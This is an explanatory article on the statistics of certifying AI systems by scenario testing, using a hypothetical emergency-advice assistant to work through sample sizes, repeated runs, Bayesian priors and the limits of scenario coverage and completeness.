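# How many scenarios regulators need to certify an AI system

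## What it means to certify an AI system by scenarios

In scenario testing, testers judge whether a system is safe enough to use by describing situations it may encounter, running it in each one and recording whether it behaves acceptably. Much of the vocabulary comes from automated driving, where the older method was to drive until the accident statistics became convincing. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, judged that proving safety by distance driven would be economically unacceptable for highly automated vehicles, and proposed deliberately varying the situations instead. The same approach can be used for an AI system that gives medical advice or scores loans, but someone has to decide how many scenarios are enough.

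A result such as "5,000 scenarios, no failures" supports a certification decision only once somebody has stated how often the system may fail, which population of situations that rate refers to, and how much confidence the decision requires. *Towards a Common Testing Terminology for Software Engineering and Data Science Experts* (Jöckel, Bauer and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of requiring 99.9% confidence that the true accuracy of a component that learns from data is at least 95%, measured on data that represent the intended use. Changing either figure changes the number of tests needed. Rule-makers have been reluctant to fix a number in advance. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), an entry on a website that tracks vehicle regulation, summarises a proposal on automated driving systems that encourages manufacturers to justify the number of scenarios they chose.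 The drafters removed earlier references to statistical methods for setting the sample size.

### An assistant that advises on emergencies

A hypothetical assistant talks with patients and tells them whether to seek emergency care. It holds one million conversations a year, 2% of them (20,000) concern a real emergency, and the authority tolerates one missed emergency per 10,000 conversations, or 100 a year. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

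Only an urgent conversation can contain a missed emergency, so the same tolerance can also be stated as 100 misses among 20,000 urgent conversations, or one in 200. The choice of population greatly affects how a result looks. An assistant that recognises 99% of emergencies misses 200 a year, twice the limit, even though 99.98% of all its conversations contain no missed emergency.

The tolerance also covers only one kind of failure, missing a patient who needs hospital care. An assistant that sent every patient to hospital would miss no one, but it would send 980,000 people there needlessly each year. A real authority would also want a limit on false alarms.

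### Scenarios and the space they come from

A scenario describes a situation and how it unfolds, so that testers can observe and judge a system's behaviour in it. The course of events matters because many failures develop over time. For example, a system may fail to connect a patient's headache with a stiff neck mentioned five messages later. To run a scenario as a test, testers must add criteria for passing and failing. Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving*, use the term "test case" only for a scenario with such criteria.

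Menzel and colleagues distinguish three levels of detail for scenarios. A functional scenario describes a situation in ordinary language, such as a car following a truck around a curve in the right lane of a two-lane motorway. A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and ranges, such as lane width, curve radius and each vehicle's position along the lane, with the condition that the truck stays ahead. Engineers can attach a probability distribution to each range. A concrete scenario picks one value for every parameter. Testers can run only concrete scenarios, and a single logical scenario with continuous ranges yields infinitely many. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) still starts from these three levels, though some researchers now add a machine-readable version of the functional description between the functional and logical levels.

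The same levels apply to the patient assistant, though imperfectly. "An older adult mistakes a heart attack for indigestion" is a functional scenario. The logical scenario might vary the patient's age, the hours since the pain began, other illnesses, and the order in which the patient mentions symptoms. In one concrete scenario, a 67-year-old woman writes, three hours after onset, that she feels sick and has pressure under her breastbone. The assistant passes if it tells her to get emergency help at once. Ten parameters with five values each give 9,765,625 combinations, almost ten times the number of conversations the assistant holds in a year. This count excludes differences in wording, which has no natural range of values.

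A count of scenarios therefore means little without their level of abstraction. Twenty functional scenarios can cover a wider range of situations than 20,000 concrete ones drawn from a single logical scenario.

The scenario space is everything that could arise within the intended use. Its outer limit is the operational design domain, the stated conditions under which a system is designed to work. For the assistant, the conditions might be that users are adults in one country, writing in English about their own symptoms. A parent who writes about a baby is outside that domain, and tests with adults describing their own symptoms don't justify relying on the advice that parent receives.

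Bespoke scenarios are written by testers for one system and its intended use, without drawing on a shared benchmark. An example from Menzel and colleagues illustrates why they can be needed. Testers of a motorway pilot have to describe road geometry and weather, while testers of a parking-garage pilot have to describe the building's layout and may not need the weather. Medical examination questions are a similarly poor match for an AI assistant for patients, because the questions usually present facts already selected for relevance, which patients don't do when they describe their problems.

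The design domain settles which situations count. How often each one occurs is a separate matter, and the name for it is the operational profile: a probability distribution over the situations of real use. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, use it to define the failure rate as the probability that the system fails in a scenario drawn at random from the profile. If the scenario space divides into groups, the overall rate is a weighted sum:

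θ = p₁θ₁ + p₂θ₂ + … + pₙθₙ

Here θ is the overall failure rate, pᵢ is the share of real use in group i, and θᵢ is the failure rate within that group.

Suppose that a quarter of the assistant's urgent conversations come from patients who describe their symptoms vaguely. The assistant misses 2% of these emergencies and 0.2% of the clearly described ones. Non-urgent conversations contribute nothing, so the sum is 0.005 × 0.02 + 0.015 × 0.002 = 0.00013, or 130 missed emergencies a year, and the product fails the requirement. Testers who wrote only clear descriptions would measure a miss rate of about 0.2%, well below the 0.5% limit. Testers who wrote equal numbers of clear and vague cases would measure about 1.1%, although the true rate among urgent conversations is 0.65%. Even large test sets of either kind would give the wrong figure without weighting the results by the profile.

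### Finding faults and estimating reliability

Debug testing and acceptance testing call for different scenarios. In debug testing, people look for faults to correct, so they sensibly pick situations where they expect trouble. In acceptance testing, they want to know how reliable the system already is, so they need scenarios that reflect the operational profile. Zhao and colleagues place scenario-based testing, as engineers usually practise it, closer to debugging, and accumulating ordinary driving closer to acceptance. They add that scenario tests can still yield a failure rate if the analysis accounts for how often each group of situations occurs and how often each situation occurs within its group.

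The number of faults found is a poor guide to safety, because faults differ enormously in how often they cause harm. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which E. Adams found that more than 60% of the faults would each appear about once in 5,000 years of operation. A team could remove hundreds of these faults without making users safer in practice.

The same caution applies to failures in hard scenarios. Suppose testers write 500 deliberately confusing emergencies and the assistant misses 25 of them, or 5%. If conversations like these make up 1,000 of the 20,000 real emergencies each year, the assistant misses about 50 of them, which leaves room for another 50 misses among the other 19,000. An assistant that misses 5% of the hard scenarios may therefore still be acceptable, but regulators need to know the profile to tell.

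Learned systems are also harder to debug. In conventional software, an engineer can trace a failure to faulty code and repair it. Jöckel and colleagues point out that a model trained on data has no comparable fault that someone could find and fix individually. Its developers have to build a new model, and the earlier test results do not automatically apply to it.

### What the authorities grant

"Certification" is a loose term here. Of the US authorities that oversee aircraft, medical devices and banks, only the aviation authority issues certificates in the ordinary sense, and it issues them for whole machines.

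The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves the design of a "product" by granting a type certificate. The FAA's *Original Design Approval Process* explains that a product is an aircraft, an aircraft engine or a propeller. The applicant submits the design, test reports and calculations. Under the federal rules in the eCFR's *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, the FAA must then find that the product meets the airworthiness requirements, or that other factors make up for any gap with an equivalent level of safety. For an aircraft, the FAA must also find that no feature makes it unsafe in its category. An AI component that helps fly the aircraft is not a product, so the FAA approves it as part of the aircraft or engine, or separately as an "article", which is a part, component or appliance.

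The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may market a medical device, and its list of *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* describes the entries as "authorized for marketing". The FDA's *Device Approvals and Clearances* sets out the main routes. Premarket approval, the most stringent, requires enough valid scientific evidence to give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective for its intended use. Clearance under the 510(k) procedure requires the maker to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. The De Novo route is for novel devices of low to moderate risk. Each route assesses a device with a stated purpose, but a general-purpose language model has no single purpose to assess.

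The FDA has not decided how to judge generative AI, the kind of system that would probably power the patient assistant. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, reported in August that the agency was seeking comments on a competency-based approach. The FDA describes its paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, as material for discussion, not draft or final guidance.

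US bank supervisors examine how banks manage their models but do not certify the models themselves. The Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued the current guidance on 17 April 2026, replacing their earlier text (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* makes each bank responsible for practices that suit its own risks. It contains no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, although they may still act against unsafe or unsound practices. The guidance applies to conventional statistical models and to AI that is neither generative nor agentic (able to act on its own towards a goal). A bank with a loan-scoring model therefore has to decide for itself how much testing is enough and be able to defend that decision to an examiner.

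### The argument behind a certificate

Whatever the legal form, anyone who relies on scenario tests to call a system safe enough is making an argument. Its conclusion is that the system, in use, fails no more often than the tolerable rate, with a stated level of confidence. The test results support that conclusion only together with four premises:

1. The authority or the developer has stated a tolerable failure rate.
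2. The scenarios stand for real use.
3. The grader (the person, program or AI model that decides whether the system passed) scores each result correctly, and the system behaves in use as it did in the test.
4. The version in use is the version that the testers tested.

Testing cannot determine what failure rate is tolerable, because that is a judgement about acceptable harm. Zhao and colleagues argue that the stopping rule, which fixes in advance when testers have run enough scenarios, should depend on how much remaining risk the assessors will accept. They do not settle how to set the threshold for vehicles, but raise the possibility of deriving it from accident statistics for human drivers. The patient assistant could similarly be compared with nurses on a telephone line. A limit of one missed emergency in 200 would be a marked improvement if the nurses missed one in 100, but hard to defend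 if they missed one in 1,000.

Whether the scenarios represent real use is harder to establish, because real use changes. Neurohr and colleagues warn that a set of scenario classes may be complete when engineers draw it up but incomplete by the time the vehicle reaches the road. New kinds of vehicle appear, traffic rules change, and human drivers alter their behaviour in response to the automated cars. They therefore regard constant monitoring in service as inevitable. The assistant's use could change just as easily. If the urgent share rose from 2% to 4% during an epidemic, an assistant that still missed one emergency in 200 would miss 200 a year.

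When the tolerable failure rate is small, even rare scoring errors can change the result. If a grader wrongly marks 1% of correct answers to urgent patients as failures, a perfect assistant will appear to miss one emergency in 100, twice the limit. A grader who overlooks real misses makes a more dangerous error, because the assistant then looks safer than it is. The right answer is also not always available. Jöckel and colleagues note that people label most test data by hand, that the labels can be ambiguous, and that some outcomes, such as the success of a cancer therapy, take complex observation to establish. Even correct scores can mislead if the test differs from real use. For example, simulated patients may write in fuller sentences than frightened real patients, and an assistant that does well in the simulation may do worse in practice.

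Aviation rules formally control changes to the version being tested. Under the eCFR text, an applicant may not change an aircraft or part between showing that it conforms to its design and presenting it to the FAA for test, unless the agency authorises the change. A design change extensive enough to require a substantially complete new investigation requires a new type certificate. Software suppliers change their products more often. The assistant's developer might replace the underlying language model every few months, leaving the authority with results for a system that patients no longer use. Running the old scenarios again only partly solves this, since the developer has by then seen them and may have used them to build the new model. Jöckel and colleagues therefore call for a fresh test set whenever developers build a new model after a failed test, which means supplying the required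 number of scenarios again each time.

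## How many passed scenarios a failure rate requires

Suppose that a system fails in a share p of the scenarios in its operational profile, and that testers draw n scenarios from that profile independently of one another. The system passes each one with probability 1 − p, and all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Once this second probability is 5% or less, a system that fails at rate p or worse would seldom get through without a failure. A clean result then rejects such rates at 95% confidence:

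(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For small p this is close to 3/p, so ruling out a rate ten times lower takes ten times as many scenarios.

| Failure rate to reject | Scenarios needed, all passed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion |

The patient assistant is allowed to miss at most one emergency per 10,000 conversations, so it has to handle 29,956 test conversations without a miss, which is about 11 days of real use. Only about 600 of those conversations would concern an emergency. Testers who know what share of conversations are urgent can avoid most of this testing by sampling urgent conversations separately.

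At least one certifier, the Austrian company TÜV AUSTRIA, already builds on this kind of test. Its scheme, described in *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025), requires a statistical definition of the system's domain, minimum performance levels set according to risk, and a statistical test on independent samples from that domain.

The 95% confidence level is a convention. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes 46,050 scenarios passed without a failure at 99% confidence, but 6,932 at 50%. Kalra and Paddock write in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report on test-driving autonomous cars, that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% for vehicle components. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues point out in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) that ISO 21448, an international standard for the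 safety of driver assistance and automated driving, prescribes no confidence level. They regard lowering the level without good justification as a major threat to the validity of the result.

The 95% confidence figure describes how severely the test challenges an unreliable system, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. It is not the chance that a system that passes is safe enough. Suppose developers submit 100 assistants, of which 90 miss emergencies slightly more often than the authority tolerates and ten never miss one. Four or five of the 90 will pass by luck, along with all ten good ones, so nearly a third of the approved products will be over the limit.

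### When some scenarios fail

A test that allows no failures can also reject systems that are better than required. An assistant ten times better than required, with one failure in 100,000 conversations, has a 26% chance of failing the 29,956-conversation test. An assistant only twice as good as required has a 78% chance of failing it.

Allowing a few failures makes the test fairer, at the price of more scenarios. The general rule that Betschinske and colleagues set out for road testing uses the Poisson distribution, which approximates the number of rare events in a long series. If the test allows k failures, n has to satisfy:

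e^(−np) × [1 + np + (np)²/2! + … + (np)^k/k!] ≤ 0.05

| Failures allowed | Scenarios needed | For the assistant | Pass rate if twice as good as required | Pass rate if ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/p | 29,956 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4.74/p | about 47,400 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 6.30/p | about 63,000 | 39% | 97% |

Testers have to choose the row before they start. Suppose they plan for no failures, see one, extend the test to 47,400 scenarios and accept the system if no other failure appears. An assistant exactly at the limit then has a 7.6% probability of passing instead of 5%, because the extension gives it another chance. If they would also extend the test to 63,000 scenarios after a second failure, the probability rises to 9.4%. Betschinske and colleagues therefore rule out extending a fixed test.

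The statistician Abraham Wald developed sequential tests, which let testers check results as they arrive because the stopping rule accounts for the repeated checks. These tests help mainly when failures occur, since testers don't have to start again, and they rarely shorten a test with no failures. Betschinske and colleagues calculate that, at 99% confidence, Wald's test can need fewer scenarios than the zero-failure minimum only if its designers accept a chance of more than about 92% of rejecting a system that is good enough.

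Correcting faults and running the same scenarios again does not show that the assistant meets the limit, because after the repairs the old set is no longer the random sample that the formula assumes. Suppose the assistant has 100 separate faults, each of which causes a miss in one conversation in 100,000. Together they cause one miss in 1,000, ten times the limit. A test of 29,956 conversations will expose about 26 of the faults. If the developers repair all of these perfectly, the assistant will pass every scenario in the set, but the remaining 74 faults will still cause 7.4 misses per 10,000 conversations. The assistant would fail about 22 scenarios in a fresh set of the same size.

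Real repairs may also do harm. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program. They think the only way to become confident that a fix has introduced no new fault is to run the repaired program for a long time without seeing a failure caused by the fix. Even successful repairs bring diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. In the test data they give for a command and control system, total test time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

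### Repeated runs

A language model's output is usually partly random, so an assistant can pass a scenario once and fail it the next time. Running each scenario several times reveals these failures, but the runs are not independent tests. If a patient who describes a heart attack as indigestion misleads the assistant in one run, the same description is likely to mislead it in another.

Let r be the correlation between the results of two runs of one scenario. At r = 0, the runs are as informative as separate scenarios, and at r = 1 every run repeats the first result. If the overall failure rate is 1% and r is 0.5, a scenario that has failed once will fail about half of its further runs. When testers run n scenarios m times each, correlation multiplies the variance of the measured failure rate by 1 + (m − 1)r. The runs are therefore worth this many independent tests:

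effective sample = nm / (1 + (m − 1)r)

With 300 scenarios, ten runs each and r = 0.5, the 3,000 runs are equivalent to 3,000/5.5, or about 545, independent tests. If all of them pass, a regulator can rule out a failure rate above about 1 in 180. A regulator who counted them as 3,000 independent tests would wrongly rule out any rate above 1 in 1,000. More runs per scenario add little, because the effective sample cannot exceed n/r, which is 600 here.

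Repetition can still be worthwhile when scenarios are expensive to write and cheap to run. At the same correlation, running about 16,500 scenarios ten times each would provide as much evidence as running 29,956 scenarios once. But if every run passes, testers can't estimate the correlation, r, from the results. They have to take it from earlier tests or assume the worst case, r = 1, in which 300 scenarios count as 300 however many times each is run.

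Three thousand conversations made by changing the names and ages in 300 originals are not 3,000 independent draws. Zhao and colleagues, whose definition of the failure rate is used above, warn that independence and a constant failure probability are assumptions that may not hold in practice. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) accounts for doubt about independence by having the assessor state in advance how confident they are that one failure makes the next more likely, or less likely.

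### What earlier evidence can save

The calculations so far have used only the test results, but an authority usually knows something about a system before testing. Bayesian statistics lets it use that knowledge. The assessor describes their uncertainty about the failure rate with a probability distribution, called the prior, and updates it with the test results. The result is a direct statement about the system, such as "the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 with 95% probability".

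One convenient family of priors is the Beta(1, b) distribution, in which a larger b means a stronger belief that failures are rare. After n passed scenarios and no failures, the probability that the failure rate is at most p is:

1 − (1 − p)^(n + b)

The prior therefore has the same effect as b passed scenarios. With b = 1, which treats every failure rate as equally likely, the assistant must pass 29,955 scenarios instead of 29,956. With b = 10,000 it must pass only 19,956, but an assessor who adopts that prior must already believe there is a 63% chance that the assistant meets the limit.

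Even priors meant to express ignorance can lead to different requirements. Betschinske and colleagues compare the flat prior with Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice that places more weight on rates near zero. For the assistant, Jeffreys' prior would reduce the requirement by more than a third, to about 19,200 scenarios, without using any knowledge of the product. They recommend the flat prior until there is an accepted method for turning expert knowledge and experience with earlier systems into a prior.

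A good track record is limited evidence of future success. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has produced a sufficiently reliable product every time in n projects. If the observer knew nothing about the method beforehand, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, the chance of failure on the next is still 1 in 12, even assuming that the new project resembles the old ones.

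Conservative Bayesian inference asks how little an assessor may safely assume. In the version that Zhao, Salako and colleagues present, the assessor does not have to choose a whole distribution. They state only what they can defend, for example that they are 80% confident that the failure rate is no higher than 1 in 100,000. Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer. If the test shows no failures, this prior places the 80% exactly at 1 in 100,000 and the other 20% just above the tolerable limit. Write c for the prior confidence, ε for the rate it refers to and p for the limit. The assessor may then claim at least this much confidence that the system meets the limit:

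c(1 − ε)ⁿ / [c(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − c)(1 − p)ⁿ]

To reach 95% confidence in the assistant, an assessor who starts at 90% needs about 8,300 clean scenarios, and one who starts at 80% needs about 17,300. Starting at 50% takes about 32,700, which is more than the classical test requires, although confidence means something different in the two methods. Prior belief can therefore remove most of the testing, but only if it is strong. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) similarly concludes that relatively high prior confidence could reduce the test mileage for cars to a feasible level.

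For vehicles, Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest justifying the strong belief with a safety subsystem that is simple enough for conventional verification, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. The initial confidence could come from the historical share of similarly verified systems that proved free of safety faults. The assistant might have a short conventional program that sends anyone who mentions chest pain to emergency care, whatever the language model has written. This program would justify high confidence in how the assistant handles patients who mention chest pain, but not those who describe the same pain as indigestion.

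Evidence from earlier versions is riskier to use because, as Betschinske and colleagues caution, small changes to software can greatly alter its behaviour. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes recent extensions of the conservative method that still apply evidence from before a change to the new version, assuming that the change was an improvement. An authority would want to see that assumption tested for a developer that replaces its language model every few months.

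### Failure rates beyond the reach of testing

The last rows of the first table explain an old controversy. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system that is allowed to fail with a probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour flight, a typical requirement in aviation. A single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before it failed. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the average wait for the first failure would still be 114 years, and the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten copies.

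They also examined two ways around the problem. The first was to extrapolate from how the failure probability falls as engineers remove bugs. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years.

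Separate teams could instead write several versions of a program and use the majority output. If three versions each failed independently on one input in a million, at least two would fail together only about three times in a trillion. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. To show that joint failures are rare enough, engineers would have to measure them directly, which takes as long as testing the whole system. They would also have to measure joint failures if a second language model checked the patient assistant's advice, since both models might misread the same patients.

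Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly but that testers can run quickly. A flight computer, by contrast, handles ten or more inputs a second. If a system received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, testing for the same target would take 1.3 years. The patient assistant is closer to this case, because testers can simulate conversations faster than patients hold them. But they add that deciding whether an answer is correct often takes much longer than producing it.

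Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian reasoning. If a program has run for t hours without failure and the observer knows nothing else about it, it has only a 50% chance of running for another t hours without failure. Even odds of a billion failure-free hours therefore require a billion failure-free hours of testing. Someone who wants a median of a million hours to the next failure but will test for only 1,000 must essentially believe before testing that the program is that reliable. After 29,956 conversations without a missed emergency, the assistant has a roughly even chance of missing one in the next 29,956. An authority could accept those odds if it tolerated 100 misses a year, but not if it tolerated no accident in the lifetime of a fleet.

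Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure formula to cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that they are no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. Showing that the cars are safer would take longer. If their true death rate were 20% below the human rate, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same fleet. The distances are manageable for more frequent events. The cars would need 3.9 million miles without a reported injury, or 1.6 million without a reported crash, to show that they are no worse than human drivers on those measures.

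The time needed to estimate a failure rate depends partly on fleet size. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars would take 400 years to drive the 8.8 billion miles needed to estimate the death rate to within 20%. In a December 2025 post to the System Safety mailing list, headed *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor asked why they had assumed only 100 cars. With 100,000 cars, each driving for an hour on 250 days a year, it would take 14 years. But a fleet of that size would consist largely of cars already sold, so the evidence would arrive after the approval it was meant to support. Staged deployment is an attempt to use such evidence, with developers releasing a few vehicles first and expanding the fleet as safe operation raises the lower bound on the probability of further safe operation.

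Zhao, Salako and colleagues object that Kalra and Paddock's method leaves out what engineers know before road testing. They find that using this knowledge conservatively makes sound arguments feasible for certain ranges of required reliability, but that some targets are still too high to verify in practice. The international standard IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating systems at its most demanding safety level. It also recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes.

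Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back after 20 years, deny having set a fixed limit beyond which testing can prove nothing, though other writers have often credited them with one, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. What testers can show depends on the system, the evidence available and the budget, and faster computers have made very long simulated tests affordable. They argue that as the number of tests stops being the obstacle, doubts about the test equipment and how the answers are judged become more important. A developer could run 29,956 simulated conversations with the patient assistant in a short time, but if the grader overlooks half of the missed emergencies, an assistant exactly at the maximum permitted failure rate will pass 22% of the time instead of 5%.

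## What coverage of the scenario space can show

A developer can also argue for a system's safety without estimating a failure rate. The developer divides the scenario space into types, such as heart attacks, strokes and severe allergic reactions, tests the system on each type, and concludes that it is safe across the whole space. Coverage is the share of these types tested. The argument holds only if the list of types is complete, the system behaves similarly throughout each type, and the boundaries between types are not arbitrary.

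The approach is attractive because random sampling often misses rare situations. If testers draw 600 urgent conversations at random for the patient assistant, they have only a 6% chance of including an emergency that occurs in one in 10,000 such conversations. A developer who has listed that emergency will test it.

### Whether one test can stand for a type

Software testers call this method partition testing, and its record is mixed. *STADS* (2018), which treats software testing as a search for undiscovered species, recounts how Hamlet and Taylor compared it with random testing. They found that the two methods expose very similar numbers of errors, and concluded that "partition testing does not inspire confidence". Weyuker and Jeng later found that the effectiveness of partition testing depends on how the failure rate varies across the partition's parts.

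Suppose the assistant faces 100 equally common types of emergency and misses 1% of emergencies overall. If it always fails on one type and never on the others, one test per type will expose the problem, while 100 random tests have a 63% chance of doing so. If it fails on 1% of the scenarios within every type, both methods have a 63% chance. If one type instead makes up 90% of use and contains all the failures, testing each type once has only about a 1% chance of exposing the problem, because only one test covers that type, while 100 random tests still have a 63% chance.

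In conventional software, the code gives testers some basis for treating inputs alike. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, points out that testers can check every line or logical branch of such code, but that AI systems have no comparable coverage criteria. Researchers have tried measuring neuron coverage, the share of a neural network's neurons that the tests activate. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, object that a single test can satisfy this measure. *M$^3$-Test* (2026), a study of systems that answer questions about images, cites evidence that higher neuron coverage does not necessarily mean better defect detection.

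A system that passes the hardest scenario of a type may still fail easier ones. Testers often choose the hardest scenario and assume the system will pass the rest, but Sifakis reports that simulations of automated driving have contradicted this assumption. A system that gets through a complex intersection may fail after testers remove some of the other vehicles. Similarly, the patient assistant might recognise a heart attack in a confusing message and miss one in a plain message.

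### Covering combinations

The number of types grows quickly when testers define them by combining factors. Ten factors with five values each give the 9,765,625 combinations calculated earlier. Combinatorial testing avoids most of them by requiring only that, for each small group of factors, every combination of their values appears somewhere in the test set. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, describes how testers use tables called covering arrays to meet this requirement with as few tests as possible.

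In pairwise testing, every value of each factor must appear at least once with every value of each other factor. Ten factors with five values each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, so there are 1,125 combinations to cover. Each scenario contains 45 of them, and a few dozen well-chosen scenarios can cover them all.

A pairwise set of 40 scenarios leaves most combinations of three values untested, because it can contain at most 4,800 of the 15,000, or 32%. Suppose the assistant fails whenever a patient is over 80, has diabetes and mentions the pain last. If all values are equally common and independent, this happens in 0.8% of urgent conversations, which is above the 0.5% limit. The pairwise set has on average at most a 32% chance of including a given combination of three, compared with 27% for 40 random scenarios, so pairwise testing offers little extra protection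 here. Covering every combination of three values would take at least 125 scenarios and still leave most combinations of four untested.

*M$^3$-Test* shows that the guarantee also depends on what the testers count as a factor. If they treat 50 emergencies and 50 ways of describing them as two factors, pairwise coverage requires all 2,500 combinations. They could instead classify the emergencies by ten organ systems and five degrees of severity, and the descriptions by ten styles and five levels of detail. With these four factors, 100 scenarios can cover every pair of values. The testers could report 100% pairwise coverage either way, although the first approach requires 25 times as many scenarios.

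### Whether the list is complete

Tests can cover every scenario type on a list even if the list omits an important one. Glasmacher, Weber and Eckstein (2024) therefore distinguish completeness from coverage in *Towards a Completeness Argumentation for Scenario Concepts*. They call a set of scenario categories complete for a particular use if it adequately captures all relevant driving situations. A set is therefore either complete or not, while coverage is a matter of degree.

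They break the claim of completeness into smaller claims and look for evidence against each. One claim is that their basic scenarios, which describe how the automated vehicle interacts with one other road user, include every such interaction. A moment of recorded traffic that fitted none of these scenarios would refute the claim. They identified 59,253 basic scenarios in recordings of 13,499 trajectories at four urban intersections, and found at least one scenario in every second. They acknowledge that four intersections are far too few for a realistic design domain.

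This check works only if each category is defined by what it includes. A category such as "non-vehicles" would absorb objects nobody had thought about, just as "other complaints" would make any list of medical complaints complete while hiding the ones left out.

De Gelder, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles*, note that Glasmacher and colleagues don't explain what "adequately" means. De Gelder and colleagues use "completeness" mainly to refer to whether a scenario's description contains all the information needed to analyse it. A regulator who is told that a scenario set is complete should ask which meaning the developer intends.

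Coverage figures are just as sensitive to definitions. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, used recordings of German motorways to extract more than 200,000 scenarios in ten categories, such as a car cutting in. About 75% of the recorded moments belonged to at least one scenario. Adding one category, for a vehicle with no other vehicle ahead of it, would have raised the figure to 100%. They point out that two very broad categories, driving on a motorway and driving elsewhere, would also give 100%, even if the scenarios failed to capture the path of an important vehicle.

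Another of their measures takes account of how many examples there are. It combines the ten categories with 18 tags, such as "truck" or "changing lane left", and asks for n scenarios in each of the 180 combinations. If N is the number found for one combination, then:

coverage(n) = (sum of the smaller of n and N over all combinations) / (180n)

Coverage was 100% when n, the number of examples required for each combination, was 10. But one combination, in which the vehicle changes lane with another behind it while a nearby vehicle moves to the right, had only 12 examples, so it would be 12% covered at n = 100. The result therefore depends on n, and the study leaves open what level of coverage is enough.

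*Explainable Safety Argumentation for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles* (Weissensteiner and Stettinger, 2024) describes a similar problem with continuous quantities such as speed. Testers divide the range into intervals and test one value from each. Two manufacturers can both claim full coverage even if one used much wider intervals and so left more room for undiscovered failures. The paper proposes reporting the coverage figure together with how much the values vary within the intervals.

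### Estimating what nobody has seen

Suppose there are N equally likely types of scenario and each observation reveals one at random. The average number of observations needed to see them all is the answer to the coupon-collector problem, named after people who collect sets of cards:

N × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N)

If there are 100 equally likely types of scenario, testers need an average of about 519 random observations to see every type. The first 50 types take only 69 observations on average, while the last one takes 100. For a 95% chance of seeing all 100 types, testers need about 750 observations.

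Real scenario types are not equally common, and nobody knows how many there are. *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) adds a hypothetical undiscovered type to the known ones, assigns it a probability, and simulates how many recorded scenarios it would take to see them all. If developers have already recorded more scenarios than that without finding a new type, they can treat their list as including every type at least as common as the hypothetical one.

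In one invented example, developers have recorded 50,000 motorway scenarios and found 45 types. They need 46,561 scenarios for a 99% chance of seeing every type, including an unknown one that makes up one scenario in 10,000, so they can stop recording. If the unknown type were ten times rarer, they would need 512,982. The number of known types hardly matters if all of them are more common than the unknown one. With 15 known types instead of 45, the developers would need 45,930 scenarios for the one-in-10,000 case.

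These figures are close to the 46,050 passed scenarios needed to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 at 99% confidence, because waiting for a rare type to appear is mathematically the same as waiting for a rare failure. Showing that a list is complete therefore takes about as many observations as showing that failures are equally rare. However, the observations may be easier to collect, because developers can record traffic without running the system and reuse the recordings when the system changes.

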